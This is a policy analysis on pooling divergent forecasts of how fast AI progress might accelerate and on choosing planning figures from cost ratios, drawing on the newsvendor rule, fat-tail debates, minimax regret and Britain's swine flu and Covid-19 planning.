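If the three estimates of the chance of a 10x jump (1%, 5% and 35%) are weighted equally, the combined chance is 13.7%. The mode and the median are both 2x, but the mean is 3.2x, and almost 1.4 of that comes from the possibility of a 10x jump.

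A linear pool keeps any outcome that one group takes seriously, and it becomes wider when the groups disagree. The pool's variance, the usual measure of spread, equals the average of the groups' variances plus the variance of their means. In the example, the variance of the means is about a quarter of the total. Gneiting and Ranjan's *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that the pool is too wide if every expert states the right amount of uncertainty, but can suit overconfident experts. Overconfidence seems to be the more common problem. By a conventional statistical test, only 26% of the 530 experts in Cooke's post-2006 studies gave acceptably accurate probabilities.

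Some statisticians prefer to average quantiles. Here they would average the groups' 90% quantiles of 2x, 3x and 10x and report 5x. Lichtendahl and colleagues' *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) found that this method beat the linear pool on forecasts of economic growth and inflation. However, Cooke's *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022) found that averaged quantiles failed the accuracy test in 28 of 49 studies, while the equal-weight pool failed in 2. The method seems especially unsuitable for capability jumps. If the groups disagree about whether a feedback loop will start, averaging gives 5x, which none of them considers possible. Averaging all the quantiles also gives 10x a probability of only 1%, the same as the least worried group's estimate.

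### Averaging log-odds

The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and forecasters can average the logarithms of their odds instead of their probabilities. With more than two outcomes, the equivalent method is the logarithmic pool:

p(x) = c · p₁(x)^w₁ · p₂(x)^w₂ · p₃(x)^w₃

The constant c makes the results add up to one. In the example, the method nearly halves the chance of a 10x pace, from 13.7% to 7.4%. The result also depends on how the agency divides the question. If it asks only whether the pace will be 10x or not, the chance is 6.2%.

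Very low probabilities strongly affect a logarithmic pool. If group A lowered its probability of 10x from 1% to 0.01%, the pooled figure would fall to about 1.7%, while the linear pool would barely move. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains when this is an advantage. In its example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and another under the second, and neither finds it. Each then gives the third bed a probability of about 50%. The linear pool stays at 50%, but the logarithmic pool correctly rises to about 95%, because each expert's near-zero probability for the bed they checked reflects information the other lacked.

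An agency should therefore ask group A why it gives 10x only 1%. If A has evidence that a chip shortage rules out that pace, the logarithmic pool is the better choice. If A only extrapolated a trend, it never considered the mechanism C has in mind, and the logarithmic pool would almost remove the effect of C's warning on the combined estimate because of that omission. Neyman notes that logarithmic pools usually do better than linear ones on real data. But for a rare and damaging outcome, the linear pool is the safer default unless someone can explain the low probabilities.

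### Weighting by track record

Weighting experts equally ignores differences in their skill. In Cooke's classical model, experts first answer questions from their own field whose true answers are known or soon will be. For each question, they give a median and a range that should contain the truth nine times in ten. Experts get more weight when the truth falls inside their ranges about that often and when those ranges are narrow.

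In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that these weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies. That comparison favours the method because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, but Cooke reports that the method also beats equal weights on new questions. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) found that most of the methods they tested performed about equally well, and that most beat the simple average.

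Track records of this kind hardly exist for AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, and that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. An agency could ask the groups to predict capability scores six months ahead and adjust the weights slightly as results arrive, but nobody has a record of predicting a tenfold pace.

Small shifts in the weights can still matter. Suppose A and B have done better on such questions, so the agency gives each of them 40% of the weight and C 20%. The chance of 10x falls to 9.4%, and the 90% quantile drops from 10x to 3x. If A and B have equal weights, the drop comes when C's weight falls below about 22%. The change would be smoother with more than four possible values, but an agency planning around this quantile would still rely on a distinction between weights that no track record could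 justify.

### Forecasters who share evidence

How much weight agreement between forecasters deserves depends on whether they relied on the same evidence. Neyman imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A forecaster who sees it land heads once should give heads a two in three chance on the next flip. If two forecasters say "two in three" after watching the same flip, the combined estimate should stay at two in three. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the estimate should rise to three in four. Averaging therefore works when forecasters share their evidence, but it is too cautious when their evidence is separate. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, advise moving an average further from the starting assumption when the forecasts come from widely different sources,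 and hardly at all when they come from close colleagues.

AI forecasters mostly resemble the pair who watched the same flip. They read the same METR studies and the same index scores, and several of the projections for 2027 extend the same recent trend. If every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, then n of them are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8, and no number of them can be worth more than two. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, applied a model with equal correlations to economic surveys. The March 2026 version of *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* puts the point at which extra forecasters add little at between five and ten.

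Surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, but it is doubtful that they did so independently, because survey respondents, traders and modellers all react to the same new AI models. Sarma and colleagues treat the shared move as a stronger signal on the grounds that the methods are independent, though they also observe that markets often move quickly after a major release. In Cooke's panels, agreement among the experts did not predict how accurate the panel would be.

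Correcting for shared evidence can raise or lower the pooled chance of 10x. If A and B worked from the same dataset, the agency might count them as one source, weighting A and B at 25% each and C at 50%. The chance of 10x would then rise to 19%. If B and C shared data instead, the same correction would lower it to 10.5%.

### Measurements and projections

Averaging METR's figure of about 2x for Anthropic in the recent past with a forecast of 10x for 2028 gives 6x, which is neither what METR measured nor what the forecaster expects. In the example, adding METR's measurement as a fourth group that gives 2x a 100% chance would cut the chance of 10x to about 10%, even though the measurement covers none of the next two years.

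A measurement is more useful as a test of the projections. Under Bayes' rule, the agency would multiply each group's weight by the probability the group had given the measured result, then rescale the weights. If, to use invented figures again, A had given a 20% chance to a current pace of about 2x, B 50% and C 40%, equal weights would become 18%, 45% and 36%. If the groups' own forecasts stayed the same, the chance of 10x would rise slightly, to 15%, because C had expected the pace to reach 2x before rising further. A measurement of today's pace is evidence against a forecast of rapid acceleration only if that forecast implied a different pace today.

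### Can any weights be justified?

Some researchers object to any pooling under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on how the system works or how likely its outcomes are. Group C may expect AI to take over nearly all research while A expects lasting bottlenecks, and no existing record shows which is right. Equal weights are then as arbitrary as any others. The pooled estimate also depends on which groups were invited. If a fourth group joined and agreed with A, the pooled chance of 10x would fall from 13.7% to 10.5%, even though nobody had learned anything new. Sarma and colleagues want planners to study the models of technological change behind the forecasts rather than average the forecasts as if they were independent data points.

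The agency could instead report the full range without weights, stating that the chance of 10x is between 1% and 35% and explaining why A and C disagree. Readers could then see the reasons behind the estimates. But the most extreme groups set both ends of the range, however weak their arguments, and officials can choose whichever end suits them. Ord expects many government ministers to do this with AI forecasts, and calls it irresponsible.

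Defenders of pooling reply that choosing a plan implies weights anyway. Suppose a larger plan costs an extra $10 million, prevents $100 million of damage if the pace reaches 10x, and is useless otherwise. It pays off on average if the chance of 10x is above 10%. An agency that rejects it as not worth the cost is acting as if the chance were lower, which in the example means giving C less than about 22% of the weight. Planning for the worst case also implies weights. Neyman notes that the estimate with the best worst-case performance is also the one a Bayesian would choose if an adversary had picked the starting probabilities.

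This reply is correct, but it cannot show which weights are right. Rejecting the plan is compatible with any weight for C from zero to 22%, so the choice sets only an upper limit on that weight. If the plan had cost $30 million, rejecting it would have been compatible with a weight of up to 84%. The agency might also have rejected the plan because the law or the budget left no alternative. And if a measure is worth its cost at both 1% and 35%, the agency can adopt it without choosing weights.

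Implied weights are most useful for checking whether an agency's decisions are consistent. If it turns down standby computing power on terms that make sense only if the chance is below 10%, and hires emergency staff on terms that make sense only if it is above 20%, it should reconsider at least one of those decisions. It can make such conflicts easier to spot by publishing each group's probabilities beside the equal-weight pool, with the results under other weights that someone is willing to defend. In the linear pools above, the chance of 10x ranges from about 9% to 19%. If the same plan is best across that range, the agency doesn't need to settle the weights. If not, it would do better to find out why A and C disagree about automated AI research than to keep arguing about weights.

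## How do the costs of error determine the figure?

Even if all three groups of forecasters accepted the pooled probabilities, the agency would still need to know what it loses by preparing for too little and what it wastes by preparing for too much before it could decide what to prepare for. Operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should run, has a standard answer for the simplest case, in which a newsvendor must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless, and each customer who arrives after the papers run out is a lost sale.

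### The newsvendor rule

Let U be the cost of one unit too little and O the cost of one unit too much. For the agency, a unit is one multiple of the earlier pace of AI progress, so if it prepared for 3x and the pace reached 5x, it would be two units short. Let F(x) be the probability that the pace is x or less.

Suppose the agency has prepared for x and is thinking of adding a little more. With probability F(x) the addition turns out to be useless and wastes O per unit. With probability 1 − F(x) the agency needs it and saves U per unit. The addition pays for itself on average as long as

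(1 − F(x)) × U > F(x) × O

which is the same as

F(x) < U / (U + O)

The agency should therefore stop adding when the cumulative probability reaches U/(U + O). If only certain values are possible, it should take the smallest one whose cumulative probability is at least that fraction, as the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products* explains. When the two costs are equal, the fraction is one half and the figure is the median. When U is four times O, the figure is the 80% quantile, and when U is nine times O, it is the 90% quantile.

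McGraw Hill's textbook supplement *Derivation of the Optimal Policy for the Stochastic Single-Period Model* reaches the same result with calculus and breaks down the two costs. If a unit costs c to buy and h to hold unsold, and a shortage costs p per unit, the fraction is (p − c)/(p + h). A shop that is one unit short loses p but saves the purchase price c, so U is p − c. A unit too many costs c + h. Stock already on the shelf doesn't change the target. The shop buys only enough to reach it, or nothing if it already has enough.

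In the Wolfram example, demand follows a bell curve centred on 350 with a standard deviation of 100, and the costs give a fraction of 0.88. The shop should therefore order 469 units, a third more than the most likely demand. The order is larger because of the costs, not because the shop has inflated the chance of high demand. A shop with different costs would use the same probabilities. If the agency's advisers have already raised their forecasts to be safe, applying the rule to those forecasts counts the same caution twice.

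According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), a forecaster can't choose the best single number without knowing how errors will be penalised. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) gives the standard cases. The mean is best if the cost grows with the square of the error, and the median if it grows in proportion to the error. A quantile is best if the cost is proportional but steeper on one side. The most likely value is best if every miss costs the same, whatever its size or direction, so planning for it assumes costs that few agencies face.

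### Applying the rule to the three groups

In the equal-weight pool, the cumulative probability is 28.3% at 1.5x, 61.7% at 2x, 86.3% at 3x and 100% at 10x. The planning figure is 2x for cost ratios from about 0.4 to 1.6, 3x from about 1.6 to 6.3, and 10x above that. The table gives the average cost of each choice, where one unit of excess costs 1.

| Prepared for | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 4 | Cost ratio 10 |
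|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.7 | 6.8 | 17.0 |
| 2x | **1.5** | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| 3x | 1.7 | **4.6** | 10.3 |
| 10x | 6.8 | 6.8 | **6.8** |

Officials who agree on the probabilities but want different figures should therefore argue about the cost of falling short. They need to know only which band the ratio falls in, not its exact value. Near the edge of a band, choosing the wrong figure adds little to the average cost. At a ratio of 6, for example, preparing for 3x costs 6.5 on average and preparing for 10x costs 6.8. The wrong figure adds much more when the ratio is far from the edge. At a ratio of 1, preparing for 10x costs more than four times as much as preparing for 2x.

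The weights matter too. If the agency gives only 20% of the weight to group C, the group most worried about a 10x pace, the ratio must exceed about 9.6 before 10x becomes the right figure. So at a ratio of 8, the choice between 3x and 10x depends on how much the agency trusts group C.

### Where the rule breaks

The rule assumes that each extra unit of shortfall costs the same as the last. In an exercise from the McGraw Hill supplement, a campus bookstore expects to need between 40 and 60 textbooks, with every number equally likely. It loses $1 on each unsold book and pays $2 extra for each book it rush-orders. At that cost ratio of 2, the rule gives 53 books. But any rush order also carries a flat charge of $14, so the first missing book costs more than the others, and the best order rises to 58. An agency might face a similar flat loss if a single untested model could cause a disaster,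 no matter how late the tests were.

Costs can also grow faster than the shortfall. Testers may clear a small backlog by working late, but a large one makes their results useless to everyone who depends on them. If the cost grows with the square of the shortfall, a shortfall of one unit still costs 1, but a shortfall of seven costs 49. In the pool, with O also at 1, the best figure rises from 2x to about 6.8x.

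Some protection works only when it is complete. Suppose a system for testing models within days costs 6 units to build, prevents a loss of 50 if the pace reaches 10x, and does nothing if half finished. With a 13.7% chance of 10x, it prevents an average loss of 6.8, which is more than it costs, so it is worth building. An agency that weighed one piece at a time would never start, because the first piece achieves nothing by itself. In such cases planners have to compare complete plans, including doing nothing.

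A fixed budget changes the price of preparing because each dollar has other uses. With a purchase price of 1, a shortage cost of 10 and no holding cost, the textbook formula gives a fraction of 0.9, so the agency should prepare for 10x. If the same dollar could do three dollars' worth of good elsewhere, the true price is 3, which lowers the fraction to 0.7 and the planning figure to 3x.

The newsvendor also starts afresh every morning, but some of the agency's mistakes would last. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, notes that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which favours acting early, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which favours waiting. *Policymaking for posterity* adds that when people expect to learn more, greater uncertainty about damage can raise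 or lower the best level of action today. AI involves both kinds of irreversibility, since nobody can recall a stolen model or recover the cost of a laboratory built for a jump that never came.

Finally, a government's plans may affect the pace of AI, whereas a newsvendor's order doesn't affect how many customers come. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up development. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a schedule that companies followed for fear of falling behind. If a government announced that it was preparing for 10x, AI developers might take this as a sign that their rivals expected 10x. The agency would then need a separate set of probabilities for each plan it was considering.

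### When no finite figure is best

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a more basic problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). When people must estimate the spread of a distribution from limited data, their uncertainty about the spread gives even a bell curve a "fat" tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks only slowly. In Weitzman's model, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average benefit of setting aside a little more for the future is infinite. This result is known as the dismal theorem. Read literally, it means that society should give up almost all its income to limit warming. Weitzman's very rough guess was a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C.

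It is hard to tell from data whether a tail is fat. Pindyck compares two distributions that both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of warming above 20°C is 1.7% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.0045% under the thin-tailed one, almost 400 times lower. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which is right.

If costs are linear, the newsvendor rule can give a finite figure even when the distribution has a fat tail, because the rule depends only on the chance of exceeding each figure. Suppose the chance that the pace of AI exceeds a multiple m is 1/(1 + m). The mean pace is infinite, but the 90% quantile is 9x, so an agency with a cost ratio of 9 would prepare for 9x. But if the cost of a shortfall grows with the square of the gap, each extra unit of preparation saves an amount proportional to the average remaining gap. That average is infinite at every figure,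 so no finite figure is best.

Pindyck objects that no loss is infinitely bad. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, even for people close to ruin, the result is no longer infinite. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, adds that Weitzman's kind of utility function implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however unlikely it is to hit. Weitzman had anticipated such fixes, which replace infinity with a very large number whose size depends on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

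Other critics accept the fat tail but dispute what follows for policy. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that society should spend only a finite amount on protection even where Weitzman's method applies. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that this argument assumes people can pass a certain sum safely to the future. If spending only improves the odds, the problem can return. In Millner's model the probability of warming T falls as T^(−g), damage grows as T^γ, and η measures aversion to risk. The benefit of extra spending is finite only if

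g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

If γ is 2, as in a well-known climate model, and η is 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, then g must exceed 3. In one published distribution for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, g is only 2. Millner accepts the objection to infinite losses but leaves society to decide how bad a catastrophe is.

Nordhaus suggests a test in which a city writing a building code plans for the worst earthquake in a century, then repeats the analysis for the worst in a thousand years and in ten thousand. The most extreme earthquakes don't matter to the decision if the required distance from the fault levels off, but they determine it if the distance keeps growing, for example from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000. An agency can run the same test by changing the highest value in its pool. At a cost ratio of 10 the figure is 10x, but if group C's highest value were 20x or 40x, with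 the same probability, the figure would rise to match. Above a ratio of 6.3, the rule returns the highest value anyone has put forward.

That changes if the loss has a ceiling. Suppose it can't exceed 50 units, perhaps because the agency would have failed completely by then. With a top value of 10x, the best figure is still 10x. With a top value of 20x, it drops to 3x, because full preparation now costs far more than it can save. Raising the top value can therefore lower the planning figure. Nordhaus makes a related point about asteroids, that the very worst outcomes shouldn't affect the choice of policy if no policy can prevent them.

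### Choosing without probabilities

Minimax regret lets a planner choose a figure without using probabilities. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines the regret of an action as how far it falls short of the best action for the situation that actually arises. The planner finds the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option for which it is smallest. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer this to picking the option with the least bad worst outcome. If one scenario is a disaster whatever anyone does, a rule based on worst outcomes will favor a tiny improvement in that scenario over large gains in all the others.

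With linear costs, and possible values running from L to H, the minimax-regret figure is

L + (H − L) × U / (U + O)

This method uses the same fraction as the newsvendor rule but applies it to the range instead of the probability. For a range of 1.5x to 10x with equal costs, it gives the midpoint, 5.75x, while the newsvendor rule gives 2x. At a cost ratio of 4, the two methods give 8.3x and 3x.

The values between the extremes don't affect the figure, and 10x has the same effect whether its probability is 1% or 35%. If someone persuades the agency to include 20x, the equal-cost figure rises to 10.75x. If the agency instead dismisses 10x as not credible, the figure falls to 2.25x.

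For the winter of 2019–20, Great Britain's electricity grid operator used minimax regret across 19 scenarios to decide how much generating capacity to secure. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined the answer, 47.8 gigawatts. The result would have been the same however the other 17 changed, provided they didn't become more extreme. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts expressed concern about how extreme those two scenarios were.

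Options that nobody chooses can also change the result. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner who can choose among projects X, Y and Z picks only Y. If Z is removed, the planner picks both X and Y. A company could exploit this by proposing a project just to change whether another is picked.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) offers a compromise for planners who can't decide whether an extreme belongs in the range. The planner gives each scenario a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplies its regret by that number. The numbers need not add up to one, so the planner can lower one without raising the others. If 10x has a membership of 0.5 and the other values have 1, the equal-cost figure falls from 5.75x to about 4.3x. The planner avoids an all-or-nothing decision about 10x but still has to choose the 0.5, which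 seems no easier than choosing a probability.

Minimax regret is most useful when planners agree on the limits of what could happen but not on the odds. For AI progress, planners probably know least about those limits.

### Is preparing too little always worse?

People often argue that governments should plan for advanced AI to arrive soon because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. In newsvendor terms, they believe the cost ratio is high. Sarma and colleagues compare the two errors. If AI that transforms the economy arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, developers may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards and regulation may be chaotic. If governments prepare for that date and the AI arrives in 2050 instead, they will merely have invested early in testing, monitoring and skilled staff, all of which are useful anyway.

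But resources spent on speculative dangers aren't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source developers and hinder the use of AI for defence. They can also discourage research, and the inventions lost as a result can't be counted. These harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread widely and appear slowly. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the asymmetry, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

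Recommending measures that are useful in many futures is a sensible way to resolve the dispute, but it doesn't help with a measure that is valuable in one future and harmful in another. The case for preparing early also compares the harm from having no safeguards with the cost of the cheapest ones. Planners have to estimate U and O separately for each measure.

For monitoring, the argument that doing too little is worse than doing too much is convincing. Tests and records of AI capabilities are useful however fast AI advances, and without them a government can't tell when to take more expensive measures. Far too much monitoring also seems unlikely at present. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), reports that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies while the US government is trying to catch up. If companies do end up filing reports that nobody reads,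 the government can drop the requirement.

Security has a high U because a theft is permanent. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for security and safety, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability does far more harm than building tests for it too early. This argument is stronger for early testing than for the most expensive protection, such as isolating a company's computers from the internet, which could slow its work every day. Protection against a foreign intelligence service may also be useless until it is nearly complete, so the newsvendor rule fits it badly. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management can be a competitive advantage because countries gain from AI only what is left after accidents, misuse and disruption. If so, some security spending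 is worthwhile even at 2x, and O is lower than the spending alone would suggest.

The cost ratio for staffing depends on whether the agency can make up a shortage later. Suppose an idle tester costs $200,000 a year and the agency can replace a missing one with a contractor for an extra $600,000. The ratio is 3, so the agency should staff for 3x. If a sudden jump leaves no contractors to hire, and each missing tester means $2 million in expected damage, the ratio is 10 and the planning figure rises to 10x. A contract that guarantees extra testers in an emergency could save more than it costs by lowering the planning figure.

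The asymmetry is hardest to apply to slowing AI development. An unnecessary slowdown would delay the benefits of better AI, including medical treatments for people who can't wait. Any slowdown also changes the pace of progress, so the agency can't treat it as preparation for a given pace. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says nobody should take a decision to slow AI lightly. But it supports some preparation now, partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

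Preparing to slow AI research and slowing it have very different costs. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours building the ability to slow research, though its authors aren't certain that using it would do more good than harm. Building that ability could be a low-regret measure, and an agency might reasonably do so for a 10x pace. Using it would require much stronger evidence, because U and O could both be enormous and nobody has a good estimate of their ratio. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) avoids this problem by proposing that the United States become more resilient without restricting the pace of progress. That keeps O low, but it may not be enough if the pace itself is the danger.

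## When should planners prepare for the most likely value, and when for the highest credible one?

The cost formula needs probabilities, and emergency planners often have none they trust, so they usually settle by convention on either the most likely value or the worst one they consider credible. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an official review of how Britain handled swine flu, describes the choice ministers face early in an outbreak. They can assume the high end of the planning range and move staff and money to match until better evidence arrives. This gives the best chance of coping, but it may cost a lot and disrupt other patients' care. Or they can estimate the likely scale from the evidence so far and spend accordingly. This usually costs less, but the outbreak may overwhelm hospitals if it grows faster than the response. Hine favored neither approach but wanted ministers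 to choose deliberately, because people in an emergency tend to assume the worst when information is scarce.

### The case for the most likely value

Preparing for the worst takes people away from other useful work. In the first weeks of swine flu, health workers met direct flights from Mexico, and Hine noted that these skilled staff could have done more against the outbreak elsewhere. Similarly, testers held in reserve in case AI progress speeds up tenfold aren't examining the models that companies are releasing now.

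A central estimate also suits routine budgets. If a department runs twenty unrelated programmes, savings on some will offset overruns on others, and preparing each for its worst case would leave most of the money unspent. This argument is weaker for AI, because a tenfold pace would overload an agency's testing, security and legal teams at the same time. The mean pace in the three groups' equal-weight pool is also well above the most likely pace. If the agency's costs rise with the pace, a budget for 2x will fall short on average, so the agency needs a reserve.

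Accountability is another reason to prefer the most likely value. Auditors can compare it with what happened, and officials who keep missing in the same direction have to explain themselves. A worst case is much harder to fault, because if it doesn't happen, officials can reply that they never predicted it. They therefore have a reason to choose high figures even when preparing for them wastes money.

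These arguments are strongest when the agency can correct a mistake quickly. If it prepares for twice the earlier pace of progress and the actual pace is ten times, a service that takes a month to expand falls behind by eight months of progress at the earlier pace, while a secure laboratory that takes eighteen months to build falls behind by twelve years. The agency can therefore plan for the most likely pace when hiring contractors but may still need a higher figure for the laboratory.

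### The case for the highest credible value

Long lead times are the main practical reason to prepare for the highest credible value. British planners had expected a new flu virus to take two to four weeks to reach the country. In April 2009, the first British cases came four days after laboratories had identified the virus in Mexico and the United States, so anything that took longer than that to arrange had to be in place already. The government had stockpiled drugs and had contracts that let it buy between 30 and 132 million doses of vaccine. The upper figure was enough to give everyone two doses. As a result, Britain had a vaccine against a pandemic virus while the virus was still spreading, for the first time.

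The pandemic turned out to be mild, but Hine still judged the preparations good value, since vaccination costs little compared with the lives it can save. The contracts were less satisfactory, because one dose per person proved to be enough and GSK, unlike the manufacturer Baxter, had refused a break clause. Hine recommended contracts that leave the final quantity open. An agency preparing for a jump in AI could similarly pay a cloud provider for the right to extra computing power in an emergency, which should cost much less than buying the computers.

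The case is stronger still if the harm would be severe and permanent, because the agency couldn't make up for a shortfall afterwards. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for demanding scenarios often produces tools that work well in milder ones. This is plausible for anything an agency can use in larger or smaller amounts. For example, automated tests built for a tenfold pace would also save time if the pace only doubled. The claim is less plausible when the milder case needs a different kind of response, as Britain found in 2020.

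### How Britain chooses a reasonable worst case

The UK government has turned this reasoning into a formal procedure. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

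Individual departments choose these scenarios. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the department or other public body responsible for a risk assesses its likelihood and impact. Under older internal guidance, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a department had to base its worst case on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. The Cabinet Office encouraged it to consult its chief scientific adviser, industry and academics, and could challenge the result. Independent expert groups reviewed risks that affected many departments. The 2026 guide describes similar panels, which now include people from charities and local bodies.

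Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the British rules exclude new kinds of AI risk, because the national assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The older guidance did contain both limits. A risk needed a credible possibility of occurring within two years, which generally meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. But attacks could qualify without a probability estimate if there was credible evidence that someone intended and was able to carry one out, and that the UK was vulnerable.

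Under the current public rules, officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but still assess malicious risks over two, because malicious threats change faster. The guide sets no minimum likelihood, and its lowest category covers anything below 0.2%. The classified assessment may still have a minimum, but the public evidence suggests that the government has relaxed the rules Mengesha and colleagues describe. Even a two-year horizon would include some AI forecasts. Todd's date for near-full automation of research at Anthropic, the end of 2027, is within two years of the register's publication in July 2026. Kwa's projection of about 2032 is just outside the five-year horizon.

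Mengesha and colleagues' general complaint is more convincing than their account of the limits. A floor of 1 in 100,000 would exclude few of the AI risks that worry forecasters, and Mengesha and colleagues cite forecasts far above it. The older guidance created a bigger obstacle by letting officials set a risk aside for lack of evidence to assess it, since such evidence is often missing for something that has never happened. The 2026 guide also classes AI as a chronic risk, a gradual challenge like climate change, and the government assesses chronic risks by a separate method. Departments must show how AI could worsen sudden events, but Mengesha and colleagues object that this leaves no proper place for a sudden crisis caused by AI itself.

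One possible solution comes from the older guidance, which required departments to express the worst case for a chronic risk as an increase over a stated period. A speed-up multiplier for the next two years would fit that form well.

### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

Before 2009, British plans allowed for between 55,500 and 750,000 deaths in a flu pandemic. Planners reached the upper figure by combining two pessimistic assumptions, that half of 60 million people would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die. According to an official document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), such high rates of illness and death are relatively unlikely to occur together. Planners based the rates on twentieth-century flu pandemics. They also left out the effects of antiviral drugs, antibiotics and modern hospital care, according to another document released by the Inquiry (2023).

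In July 2009 the UK government published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu. England's Chief Medical Officer told journalists that the figure was for planning and was not a prediction. Some reported it that way, but the impression spread that the government expected 65,000 people to die. Officials later cut the figure substantially. By March 2010, 457 people had died, about 1/140 of the original worst case. The response cost £1.2 billion, of which about £655 million had gone on preparations such as vaccine contracts and stockpiles, according to Williams (2010).

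A low death toll in a pandemic doesn't prove that the planning figure was too high. If the toll has a one in ten chance of exceeding the figure, the figure will look too high nine times out of ten. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021) reproduces a 2010 statement to Parliament in which government scientists defended the reasonable worst case along these lines. They explained that it leaves out scenarios too improbable to justify the resources, and that they expected most pandemics to be milder. Planners who prepare for the reasonable worst case can therefore be fairly sure of coping.

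This defence doesn't address an objection from some of the people Hine interviewed, who said that planners made the combined figure extremely unlikely by choosing the most pessimistic value for every quantity. Suppose the rates of illness, hospital admission and death each have a one in ten chance of reaching their pessimistic values. All three would reach those values in one pandemic in a thousand if the rates vary independently, but in one in ten if they always rise together. Planners therefore can't tell how cautious the combined figure is unless they know how closely the rates are linked.

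Worst cases for AI have the same problem. A planner might multiply the fastest credible growth in computing power by the fastest credible progress in algorithms. The two could easily rise together, since better AI attracts investment and helps researchers. But a planner who hasn't checked whether they do can't say whether the result is a one-in-ten case or a far rarer one.

Hine found the flu plan too rigid as well. Officials had written it mainly with a severe bird flu in mind, and at times the response seemed to be based on the plan instead of the actual virus. Several key people doubted the planning assumptions, but apparently nobody argued persuasively for alternatives. Hine recommended reconsidering the term "reasonable worst case", because it makes a very unlikely outcome sound fairly likely. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had similar concerns, according to the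 UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011). The committee's chair wanted the public to hear about "most probable scenarios" and the range of possibilities. The government was still using the term "reasonable worst case" in 2026.

### Planning for flu and getting Covid-19

The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that by 2020 the worst case in Britain's pandemic plans had reached about 840,000 deaths. Covid-19 was involved in more than 235,000 UK deaths by the end of 2023, according to The Independent. The comparison is rough, because the worst case assumed no countermeasures and the real toll came after lockdowns and vaccines. But it suggests that planners failed because they prepared for the wrong disease, not because their number was too small.

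The public inquiry into the pandemic found that Britain's planners had relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic flu. According to a summary of its report by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, the inquiry also found that planners had concentrated on dealing with the effects of a disease instead of stopping its spread, and had paid too little attention to how one failure can cause others. It also found that Britain lacked a system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues add that the plans hadn't anticipated that people without symptoms could spread the disease.

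Birch traces how the flu assumptions affected the first weeks of the response. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in a crisis, adapted the flu worst case to the new virus. In its scenario, 80% of the population caught the virus within about nine weeks and 1% of those infected, about 520,000 people, died. SAGE also tacitly assumed that no vaccine, effective treatment or contact tracing would arrive in time. On those assumptions, strict measures in spring would only delay the epidemic until autumn, when hospitals are busier. Until 16 March, SAGE therefore advised against trying to suppress the virus completely.

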